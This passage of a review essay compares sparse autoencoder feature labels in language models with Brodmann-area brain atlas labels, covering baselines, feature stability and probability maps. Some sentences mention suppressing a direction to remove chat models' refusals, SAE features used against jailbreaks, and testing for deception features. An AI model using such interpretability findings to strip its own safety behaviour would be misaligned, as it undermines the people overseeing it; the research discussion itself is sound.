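The best evidence that a description can match a feature's effect comes from *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026). Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models have directions that favour a coherent group of tokens, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". They then removed 100 such features per layer, one at a time, in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a similar feature that had no coherent group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on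 the layer, removing the feature with the coherent group changed the score of its top token more than removing the other feature did. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the features without a coherent group.

Liu and Deng described each feature from its output side and tested it on the text that activated it most. Their result supports output-based descriptions but doesn't show whether labels based on top examples would work as well. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report one label of that kind that matched its feature's effect. They had labelled a Llama feature "encyclopedic AI-capabilities" from its top examples. Amplifying the feature introduced that style into 50% to 80% of unrelated answers, and the text stayed coherent. Suppressing it reduced the style from 97% to 40% of answers to open-ended questions.

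Danilov and colleagues preferred steering to ablation for these reasons, and labelled features in Gemma 3 4B directly from the effects of steering. They also steered the model in 150 random directions, and 86 of those passed the same test for a consistent effect. A visible, repeatable change is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular role. The kind of change was more informative, since several real features made role-play characters behave like an AI assistant and none of the random directions did.

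### Labelled features as safety evidence

Huang and colleagues list safety assessments among the possible uses of neuron descriptions, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that researchers have used SAEs to identify features active on concepts related to deception. Suppose a laboratory suppresses a feature labelled "deception" during an honesty test and the model's answers do not change. The model may already have been honest. But the feature might only detect text about deception, as the "primary" feature detects a word without making the model write it, or other features might carry the same information. The laboratory cannot tell from the unchanged answers which explanation is correct. If the answers do change, the laboratory still has to show that a random change of the same size to the model's activations would not have had the same effect.

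Intervening on a single direction can sometimes show what it does inside the model. *From Correlation to Cause* describes earlier work in which researchers suppressed one direction in chat models and removed their tendency to refuse requests. The evidence was the change in behaviour, which would have been just as strong if the direction had been labelled wrongly or not at all.

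## Do labelled features survive retraining, and do random networks yield them too?

Giving a feature a label such as "plural nouns" assumes that the network contains something definite to name. Researchers can test this by running the same labelling procedure on an untrained network to see whether the labels are still convincing. They can also retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a different random start to see whether it finds the same features.

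### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an analysis that was standard at the time found voxels whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

The cause was a missing correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis tests each voxel separately, and each test has a small chance of a false alarm. Suppose a scan has 10,000 voxels and the researcher accepts any result that chance would produce one time in a thousand. About ten voxels will pass even in a dead fish. The simplest correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm across the whole scan by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5%, each voxel would have to pass at 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005.

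*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that correction also pushes real effects below the threshold, so a replication can look very different from the original study even when the two agree.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake in an untrained language model, a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activity over each sentence, and found the main directions in which the activity varied at each layer. They then tested whether each direction correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several did at the usual 5% level, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

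### Knockoff features

With so many features in an SAE, a researcher looking for those linked to some property will find many by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a correction that uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Enkhbayar took 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M. The procedure had four steps:

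1. Generate a knockoff for each feature. The knockoffs correlate with one another much as the real features do, but they contain no extra information about sentiment.
2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, real and artificial.
3. For each feature, compute W = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the classifier's weight on the feature and β̃ its weight on the knockoff.
4. Keep the features with W of at least t, choosing the smallest t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1.

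A feature unrelated to sentiment is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score below their knockoffs by at least t therefore estimates how many unrelated features score above theirs by that much through luck. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed, which means at most 11 can have scored below their knockoffs by the same margin.

The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. That guarantee is only approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative. A feature can also fail the test without being noise or a spurious correlation, which is how Enkhbayar describes the 75% that failed. For example, a feature that responds to dates would fail because dates reveal little about whether a reviewer liked the film. A feature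 that passes could still have the wrong label, because the test only checks for a relationship with sentiment.

### Patterns that a random network inherits from its input

Correcting for chance would not remove every finding from a random network. A feature that is active on the word "terrible" predicts bad reviews even in an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes random networks as the standard of comparison. In one test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read sentiment from each layer of the ordinary, trained BERT. They did the same for 100 copies with random weights, then calculated

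p = (1 + number of random copies that scored at least as well) / 101.

Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers may still carry this information, since much of it is already present in the vectors that represent the words and remains after they pass through random layers.

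In another test, the classifiers estimated the locations of places on the globe from the activity of Pythia-160M. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after random layers. The trained layers kept slightly more than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. Training therefore made a difference, but a much smaller one than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

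### Labels for features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to feature labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
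- the same, but with the trained input and output word vectors left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but received a fresh random vector each time a word occurred.

For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked words. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance.

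The control suggests that random models yield labelled features because a given word always enters the network as the same vector. Random layers turn that vector into another consistent pattern, which an SAE can learn and a language model can label. For example, Heap and colleagues list a feature that is active on the word "tasks" and labelled as nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. In the control, the word has no consistent vector, so the SAE has no such pattern to learn. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial networks that random layers may make activity sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

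Some labels were much worse. One feature of a fully random network was most active on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

The scores sometimes do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues report that an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear gap, and that in their own results the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. They also found that the variety of words that activate a feature separated the two better than the scores did. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models, because most of their features responded to only one word or a few. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still matched their labels well.

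When a trained network and a random one get similar scores, the scores alone can't show what the trained network learned. As Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, such metrics need not distinguish learned computation from structure that was there without training. The label "tasks" may be perfectly accurate in both networks, but its high score doesn't show that the trained network learned a concept of tasks. The result also doesn't show that the trained network's labels are wrong, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that they are.

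### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared a fully trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B with three restricted ones. The first had fixed random feature directions. The second could adjust its feature directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The third had fixed random directions in its encoder, the part that determines when each feature is active, and could learn only its activation thresholds and feature directions.

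| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Near-random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the network's activity reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one feature (chance is 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels for the fully trained SAE predicted activity with 0.90 accuracy, and labels for the near-random one with 0.88 accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons and in 41 of 60 comparisons on the other two measures.

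The "near-random" directions can also reflect a lot of learning. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. That is a strong resemblance, since two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The random encoder is the most informative baseline for labels, because a label usually describes when a feature is active. Only about 30% of the random encoder's features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, so training the encoder evidently makes features easier to label. Still, some random features got good labels, much as random directions in BERT had looked meaningful to human readers.

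Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could recover known features, using artificial data built from 3,200 directions, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct activity fairly well from features that mostly differ from those that generated it.

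### How often do features come back?

If a feature is a definite part of the network, a second SAE trained on the same activity should find it too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE and varied only the random starting values. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction within about 46 degrees of it (a cosine of at least 0.7).

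On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of them and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They give two different counts for what appears to be the same setting, with 45% or 52% of features stable and 8% or 10% unstable.

Longer training reduced but did not eliminate the unstable share. The design of the SAE mattered more. An SAE trained with a penalty on absolute values had 0.3% unstable features and 81% stable ones, although it reconstructed the activity less accurately. The unstable share also varied between networks and layers, from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% for a large dictionary in Pythia-160M.

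Labels of unstable features tended to describe spelling, such as words starting with "Div", while labels of stable features more often described a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "no longer" and similar negations. Among labels that predicted activity reasonably well, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring" and 4% contained "phrase", compared with 11% and 32% of those for stable features. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable.

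Unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were less active, and this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who label the important features, since the features most likely to vanish on retraining are mostly minor.

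The repeat test also distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many labels still scored well. One possible reason for the drop is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 features may represent a different subset of them each time it is trained.

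Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence does not validate a feature's meaning. The direction may recur in all 96 SAEs and be given the same wrong label each time.

### The same space, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that different training runs represent the same region of the network's activity with different sets of directions. This could explain why some features are unstable, though an unstable feature might also be an accident of one run.

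Two SAEs can recover the same space without sharing any features. Suppose part of the activity varies in three dimensions. One SAE describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). The largest cosine between a direction in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67, so no feature recurs at the 0.7 threshold. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so each direction in one set is a sum of multiples of the directions in the other.

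Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the same plane.

In GPT-2, unstable features also occupied a smaller space than stable ones, and the space from one run fitted the unstable features of other runs well. But by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the space of unstable features still had about 60% to 65% as many dimensions as the whole layer, compared with about 80% for stable features. They acknowledge that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

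If the explanation is right, a label on one of these features describes a direction that the SAE picked out from several equally good ones. The network does contain structure there, but the three directions in the example are no more worth naming than the other three. By contrast, anatomists could find Brodmann area 44 in each brain they stained, even though it varies greatly from brain to brain.

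### Splitting and absorption

Changing the dictionary's size can also change the features. In feature splitting, an SAE spreads one concept over several features. A small dictionary might have a single feature for plural nouns, while a larger one has separate features for plural animals, foods and tools. All of these features could have accurate labels without either set being the only correct one. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that features vary with dictionary size and argued that SAEs do not find a single standard set of units.

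Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2025), is harder to notice. A specialised feature takes over part of the job of a more general one, leaving an unexpected gap in the general feature. Suppose a network records that a word starts with S along the direction (1, 0), and that the word is "short" along (0, 1). The word "short" then produces the activity (1, 1). An SAE could represent it in two ways:

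- With features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), both are active at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2 units.
- With features along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), only the second is active, at strength 1.41. The penalty is 1.41 units.

Training favours a "short" feature that includes the information about the first letter, because it can reconstruct the activity without a separate "starts with S" feature. The "starts with S" feature is then active on "sand" and "silver" but inactive on "short".

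A person who read the top-activating examples would label the general feature "words starting with S" and have no reason to suspect an exception. Changing the label to "words starting with S, except short" would not help much, because the exception is a quirk of the SAE. Anyone using the feature as a detector could also see that it was inactive on "short" and wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the first letter, when that information was present under another label.

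## Where does the comparison between atlas labels and feature labels hold, and where does it break?

Atlas labels and feature labels can both be right where they are easy to check and unreliable elsewhere. The brain's folds reliably locate Brodmann's area 44 on the crest of a ridge, but not inside the neighbouring groove. Similarly, a feature labelled "words starting with S" can stay inactive on "short".

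Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between Brodmann numbers and feature labels, so any comparison has to be inferred from two separate literatures. The dead salmon study is a well-known borrowing from brain imaging, but it concerns chance results rather than labels. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) matches activity recorded in Brodmann areas to the layers of an artificial network, so it compares regions with layers rather than two kinds of label.

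| Step | Brodmann number | Feature label |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher observes | The position of a brain activation | The texts on which a feature is most active |
| What the label claims | The cortex there has a particular arrangement of cells | The feature responds to a concept, or has a certain effect on the network |
| What stands in for that property | The folds of the cortex | Whatever the top-activating examples have in common |
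| Who chooses the label | Talairach and Tournoux, once, for every user of their atlas | A person or a language model, separately for each feature |
| Where others find it | A printed atlas, later lookup software | An online database |
| What others apply it to | Other people's brains | Other text, and sometimes other layers or networks |
| What would settle a dispute | Stained tissue from the same brain | No single test |
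| How to express an error | In millimetres | No agreed measure |

Every laboratory that used the atlas inherited the same mistakes, whereas a mistake in one feature label does not automatically affect the others. But if one language model writes all the labels from the same kind of examples, its mistakes may still share a bias.

### Folds and top examples as stand-ins

Folds and cell layers are different properties of the cortex. A researcher could study the folds in a thousand volunteers' brains without seeing any cells, so more evidence about folds would never settle where area 45 is.

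If a feature label only describes when the feature is active, top-activating examples are better evidence for it than cortical folds are for an atlas label. Each example is a real measurement of that activity, and although the examples are a biased sample, a researcher can correct the bias by running more text through the network. If the label describes what the network uses the feature for, the examples are much more like folds, because no number of examples will show what later layers do with the feature.

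A label can also be broader than its examples support. Meng and colleagues describe a feature with the stored label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activates it most is consistently "forever". For another feature, with the stored label "energetic social activities and atmospheres", the top token is consistently "lively", including in passages about debates and music. Both labels describe a general idea, but the examples show one word. The first label suggests that its feature also responds to "permanent". It might, but Meng and colleagues looked only at top examples, which are no evidence that it does.

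Neuroscientists have begun to label brain activity the way researchers label features in neural networks. *BrainExplore* (2025) labels patterns of activity in the visual cortex by finding which concepts appear most consistently in the images that activate each pattern most strongly. These labels could therefore have the same weakness as feature labels.

### What happens to the caveats

Brodmann's work reached imaging researchers mostly as one pair of labelled drawings, which Fischl and Sereno (2018), in *Microstructural parcellation of the human brain*, call a "noisy channel". The drawings combined observations from many small samples, usually from different parts of several brains, and did not show how certain each border was. Talairach and Tournoux warned readers about their own numbers, but the lookup software left the warning out. Researchers who instead compared their scans with Brodmann's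 drawings by eye had "no defined estimate of precision or uncertainty", as Fischl and colleagues put it in 2008.

Interpretability researchers publish caveats too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which describes features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, acknowledges that it is difficult to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text. It also warns that the features chosen for some of its tests had straightforward interpretations and do not represent the rest. A reader who saw only these examples quoted elsewhere could easily assume that most features are as clear.

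A Neuronpedia page for one feature of GPT-2 small gives two labels. GPT-3.5 wrote "parts of the brain or sections related to brain functions", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to different parts or areas related to the brain or body". If the feature is active on "liver", the second label fits better. The page names the language model and method behind each label, which is more information than Talairach Client gave for its Brodmann numbers, but a user can't tell from the wording alone which label to trust.

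The loss of caveats is better documented for the atlas than for features. Nobody seems to have counted how often later papers repeat a feature label without its qualifications. A careful user can also recover from the loss by testing the feature, whereas users of the atlas had no stained tissue from the atlas brain to check.

### How far the labels travel

A feature label used only for its own network avoids misalignment and differences between individuals, two of the problems that affect Brodmann numbers. Every copy of GPT-2 small has the same weights, and feature 4206 in a given SAE is the same direction for everyone who downloads it. This is a large advantage because a label usually describes the network in which someone observed the feature.

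The label still has to hold for new text, and it can fail to, as with the BERT neuron that seemed to be about songs in one dataset and historical events in another. Misalignment and individual differences also return if a researcher carries the label over to another layer, a retrained SAE or a later version of the model. The researcher then has to decide which new feature matches the old one, and there may be no match, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they retrained SAEs on GPT-2. There is little evidence on whether labels stay accurate after an update to the model itself.

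Researchers also use SAE features to study what the language areas of the cortex represent. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) predict the brain's responses to language from these features instead of a language model's raw activity. If the "forever" feature helped to predict the activity of one region, a researcher who relied on the feature's stored label might conclude that the region responds to the idea of permanence, when the evidence concerned a single word.

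### Do abstract features behave like association cortex?

Association cortex is the cortex outside the primary areas, and much of it supports functions such as language and planning. Fischl and colleagues found that the folds there are a worse guide to the borders between areas with different cell structure than they are in the primary areas. Brett, Johnsrude and Owen had already warned in *The problem of functional localization in the human brain* that uncertainty about location limits brain imaging most in areas for higher cognitive function.

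The pattern has exceptions. After Fischl and colleagues aligned the folds of ten brains, even areas 44 and 45 had a core that overlapped in all ten. Williams and colleagues compared the small ridges they studied with an atlas of areas defined by cell layers, and the overlap followed the order they expected, with a correlation of 0.80.

If features followed the same pattern, labels for particular words would be fairly reliable and labels for abstract concepts would often be wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested a very abstract label, "reasoning". They ran step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text through six language models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text. Earlier studies had interpreted features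 chosen in this way as reasoning features. The team then tried to separate each feature from reasoning:

1. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated the feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this made 45% to 90% of the features more active.
2. They took up to 20 of the remaining features per combination. A language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate each one, and reworded reasoning passages so that the feature would stop responding. None of the 248 features they tested in this way met their definition of a reasoning feature.

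Many of the 248 responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

The 45% to 90% figure includes small effects. In the combinations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail, inserting words had a large effect on 23% to 66% of the features. The second test was also hard to pass, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find texts that would make a feature fail. Features with concrete labels might have failed too, but the study did not include any for comparison. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may spread information about reasoning over many features.

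They suggest a reason why an SAE might pick up a word instead of the reasoning that goes with it. Suppose a network records the word "wait" along one direction at strength 1. What it records about the reasoning varies with the problem and the phrasing, so a typical passage spreads it over 100 other directions, all at right angles, at strength 0.1 each. The two parts have the same total size, because 100 × 0.1² = 1². If the SAE has one feature per direction and a sparsity penalty of 0.4 times the sum of the code's entries, the best code subtracts 0.2 from each strength and replaces negative results with zero. The "wait" entry falls to 0.8 and the other 100 entries become zero.

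This case is idealised, since a real SAE also learns its directions. But if the explanation is right, it has no counterpart in the brain. Errors might cluster around abstract functions in the cortex and abstract labels in networks for unrelated reasons.

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, grade features without using their labels. They calculate how strongly a small change to each token in the passage would affect the feature's activation, and turn the results into shares pₜ that add up to 1. The feature's nonlocality is the entropy of those shares:

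H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

H is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. Lin and colleagues paired reasoning features that depended on context with ones that depended on particular words. The contextual feature had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Features with high nonlocality were also harder to activate by inserting words, with a correlation of −0.46.

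The cortex's folds are a poor guide to the areas that support abstract functions, but among features the problem seems to come less from abstract features than from abstract labels on features that respond to words or positions. Lin and colleagues found an example among features that other researchers had used to defend models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Most of the effective features tracked positions in the text and did not appear to recognise harmful intent.

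Abstract features may also be fairly rare. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) counted 17.2% of the sampled features in a standard SAE as high-level, compared with 34.8% in an SAE that works on chunks of text instead of single tokens. An abstract label on a randomly chosen feature from a standard SAE therefore deserves extra suspicion. But concrete labels fail too, as GPT-4's "days of the week" label did. To show that abstract labels fail more often, someone would have to give both kinds the same test.

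### What could settle a disputed label?

Two anatomists who disagree about whether a point lies in area 45 can stain the tissue, although histology is an imperfect standard. Fischl and Sereno point out that Flechsig's myelin map correctly showed several areas that Brodmann's did not. Sectioning also introduces errors. One guideline limits how obliquely a section may cut through the cortex, but Fischl and Sereno calculated that only 46% of the cortical surface meets it in vertical slices running from ear to ear. Even so, both anatomists can examine the same cells on the same slide, and those cells exist regardless of their label.

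Two researchers who disagree about whether a feature represents deception have no equivalent of a tissue slide to settle the question. They can record every activation and still disagree about which texts are deceptive. If the label is the word "forever", a text search shows which texts fit. For reasoning, Ma and colleagues had to write a definition, which required the feature to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on text that only borrows its phrases, and respond the same way after rewording. Some of the 248 features might have met a looser definition. When a language model classifies which texts fit a label, the score also depends on how that model interprets the concept.

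*Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that abstract or nuanced features are harder to assess quantitatively, so a low number of known errors in their labels would not be good evidence that the labels are correct.

### Millimetres and meanings

The error in an atlas border can be measured as a distance. If a researcher knows that a border may be 7 mm from where the folds suggest, they can compare that distance with the scanner's resolution and list every area within that range. The atlas alone does not give these distances, which anatomists learned only by staining other brains and comparing them.

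Precision and recall measure how often a feature label fails, but not how far it is from the right description. GPT-4 gave a label about "small or minor changes" to a neuron that also responded to "major". That label is nearly right for a researcher who wants text about the size of a change, but useless for one who needs to tell small changes from large ones. The angle between two feature directions doesn't measure a label's error either, because it only measures how far apart the features are. Nonlocality can reveal that a word-level feature has an abstract label, but it can't show that the label names the wrong topic.

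### Full access and its limits

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that interpretability researchers learn from neuroscience, but they also list ways the analogy can mislead. One is that researchers have less access to a living brain than to a neural network. Ethics and technology limit what they can record or change in a brain, and a biological neuron may respond differently when they repeat an experiment exactly. Anyone with a network's weights can repeat a run, read every activation and change any of them, although some companies offer their models only through an interface that hides the activations. Researchers who publish an unchecked feature label could therefore usually have checked at least when the feature is active, though this would have taken time and computing.

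But researchers can have access to every part of a network without knowing what the parts do. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers get a false sense of understanding when they find a component that affects behaviour but don't specify the operation it performs. In their example, researchers had located factual information in certain layers of a GPT model, but a later study showed that knowing where the facts were did not guarantee that changes there would edit them as intended.

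*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in the history of both fields. Neuroscientists found neurons that responded to faces and at first offered such cells as an answer to how the brain represents objects. Later work focused on information shared across many neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still read out details of a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to them. Researchers studying image networks then similarly found units that detected particular objects, and later learned that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

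Interventions can mislead in both fields too. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the regions downstream. When a researcher removes one component of a language model, other components can partly compensate.

These comparisons mostly concern whether a component that responds to something also explains behaviour. The Brodmann case raises the more basic question of whether the component has the labelled property at all. A peak labelled "BA 45" may not have been in area 45, whereas face cells did respond to faces.

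### Are labels just harmless nicknames?

One could object that this takes labels too seriously. A researcher with 16,384 numbered features needs some way to talk about them, and "the forever feature" is easier to remember than "feature 14949". Experienced researchers know the names are rough and base their conclusions on activations and interventions, as they did with the direction behind refusals.

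Much the same was true of Brodmann numbers. According to Fischl and Sereno, researchers most commonly use "Brodmann area" colloquially, for any region of cortex defined by its structure. A reader who took "BA 45" as an approximate location and relied on the printed coordinates was not misled much when the number was wrong.

Some borrowed names are harmless. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) includes an "atlas" of a language model in which each layer is an "area" and the shading that shows where neurons lie is "tissue". A guide for non-specialists explains that the names help organise the drawing, so readers have little reason to infer anything about real tissue.

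The defence works as long as nothing depends on the name, but it fails when a researcher uses "BA 45" to look up the connections of area 45 in monkeys, because the researcher is then using the number as evidence. A reader of the results table cannot tell whether "BA 45" was meant as a nickname or as a claim about cells.

Lin and colleagues list descriptions written by language models among the usual ways of choosing which features to study, so a wrong label can also keep a feature from being tested. Suppose a researcher searches a database for "deception", finds 12 features and steers the model with each one. Steering may show that some of the 12 are mislabelled, but the researcher will never test a thirteenth feature that makes the model deceive people but is labelled "theatre and acting". If the 12 features have no effect and the researcher concludes that the model has no deception feature,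 that conclusion depends on the labels of all the features they didn't test.

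## Which checks repaired atlas labels, and which can be done for feature labels?

Anatomists repaired the Brodmann labels by staining the cortex of ten brains, whereas Talairach and Tournoux had relied on one brain and had not stained its cortex. They turned the results into probability maps, which show, for each point in a standard brain, the share of the examined brains in which a particular area covers that point. Similar checks exist for feature labels, but researchers have so far run most of them on small samples or not at all.

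### How ten stained brains become one map

Bruno and colleagues used the following procedure to map SFG4 and the other new frontal areas they found in 2024:

1. They scanned each preserved brain with MRI before cutting it.
2. They sectioned and stained the brain, then found the borders by measuring cell density.
3. They outlined each area on images of the sections and rebuilt it in three dimensions. The MRI scan let them correct for the shrinkage and distortion that cutting and staining cause.
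4. They aligned each rebuilt brain to two MNI templates, one made from a single person and one averaged from many people.
5. They overlaid the ten brains and counted, for each voxel, how many had the area there.

Suppose a brain activation peaks at a point that lies in area 44 in six of the ten brains, in area 45 in three, and in neither area in one. The researcher can report a 60% probability of area 44 and a 30% probability of area 45. In a study of 20 volunteers, about 12 would have area 44 at that point and about six would have area 45. With the Talairach atlas, the researcher would have assigned the same area to all 20.

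With only ten brains, the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten is about 26% to 88%. If areas 44 and 45 were equally common at this point in the wider population, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time. The donors were five men and five women, but only one was under 50.

Brett, Johnsrude and Owen separated three sources of error. Staining removes the first, the guess about where an area lies on the atlas brain. The map expresses the third, individual differences, as a probability. The second, misalignment, remains, and it also affects the map, because a low probability may mean that people differ or that the ten brains were poorly aligned. The map also can't show which of the 20 volunteers have area 45 at the peak.

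Researchers can apply the maps with the SPM Anatomy Toolbox, an extension to the SPM analysis package. According to the Scalable Brain Atlas, a website that displays brain atlases, the toolbox contains a probability map for every region it covers. It also has a maximum probability map, which labels each voxel with only its most likely area. At the point in the example, this map would show "area 44", just as it would if all ten brains agreed, so a researcher who copies only that label loses the uncertainty again.

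### The Julich-Brain atlas today

The maps from Jülich and Düsseldorf form the Julich-Brain atlas, which took more than 25 years of work. *A centerpiece of EBRAINS' human brain atlas is presented in "Science"* (Forschungszentrum Jülich, 2020) reports that the atlas's makers traced almost 2,000 metres of borders. The announcement, which Medical Xpress (2020) also carried, reports that Broca's region differs particularly widely between people and the primary visual area much less. Fischl and colleagues had found the same contrast when they aligned brains by their folds.

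In 2007, Devlin and Poldrack warned that tissue maps existed for only some regions. By 2019 the Julich-Brain Atlas had 100 areas covering about 70% of the brain, according to *Human visual cortex is organized along two genetically opposed hierarchical gradients*. It now has probability maps of more than 200 areas in each hemisphere, according to *Siibra* (2026), a paper on software for using the atlas. One release added 52 maps, according to EBRAINS's *New release of the Julich-Brain Atlas adds 52 new maps*. Researchers can download the maps aligned to the MNI templates, so they no longer need to convert their coordinates to Talairach's.

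The atlas often replaces Brodmann's areas instead of correcting their positions. Bruno and colleagues replaced parts of Brodmann's areas 9 and 46 with nine new areas, and *Revised cytoarchitectonic mapping of the human premotor cortex identifies seven areas* (2025) does something similar for the cortex that helps plan movements. A researcher who looks up the right Brodmann number for such a region may find that the current map doesn't use it.

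Some structures are too small to map this way. *Organization, fine structure, and stereotaxic maps of the human Bed nucleus* identifies subdivisions of that nucleus in every brain, but gives a probability map only for the whole nucleus. Each subdivision was a few millimetres across, too close in size to the 1 mm voxels of the standard brain.

### Finding an area by what it does

Researchers can avoid relying on a standard brain by finding an area separately in each volunteer. In a functional localiser, the volunteer first does a short task that activates the area. To find a face-selective area, for example, the researcher might show faces and objects and mark the voxels that respond more to faces. The researcher then measures those voxels in the main experiment. Devlin and Poldrack recommend localisers for the early visual areas, among others. They note that researchers debate how best to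 design localisers, but regard the method's value as beyond question.

A localiser measures function, so it supports a claim about "the face-selective voxels in this volunteer" but can't justify a Brodmann number.

Devlin and Poldrack advised researchers who had neither a tissue map nor a localiser to report only the folds. For a group, they suggested reporting the share of participants with activation in each location, such as 81% in the back of the triangular part and 19% in the front of the opercular part. Readers can then see how much the participants differed.

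Nearly all imaging reports used Brodmann numbers in 2005, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, so it is hard to tell how many researchers changed their habits. In 2018, Fischl and Sereno still described the loose, colloquial use of Brodmann labels as the most common one. Devlin and Poldrack also asked journals to decide whether authors could infer a Brodmann number from the Talairach atlas or needed evidence from tissue. Without such a rule, a reader who sees "BA 44" in a table has to search the methods section to learn whether it came from ten stained brains or from the Talairach atlas's 1988 plates.

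### Taking the surfer out of the picture

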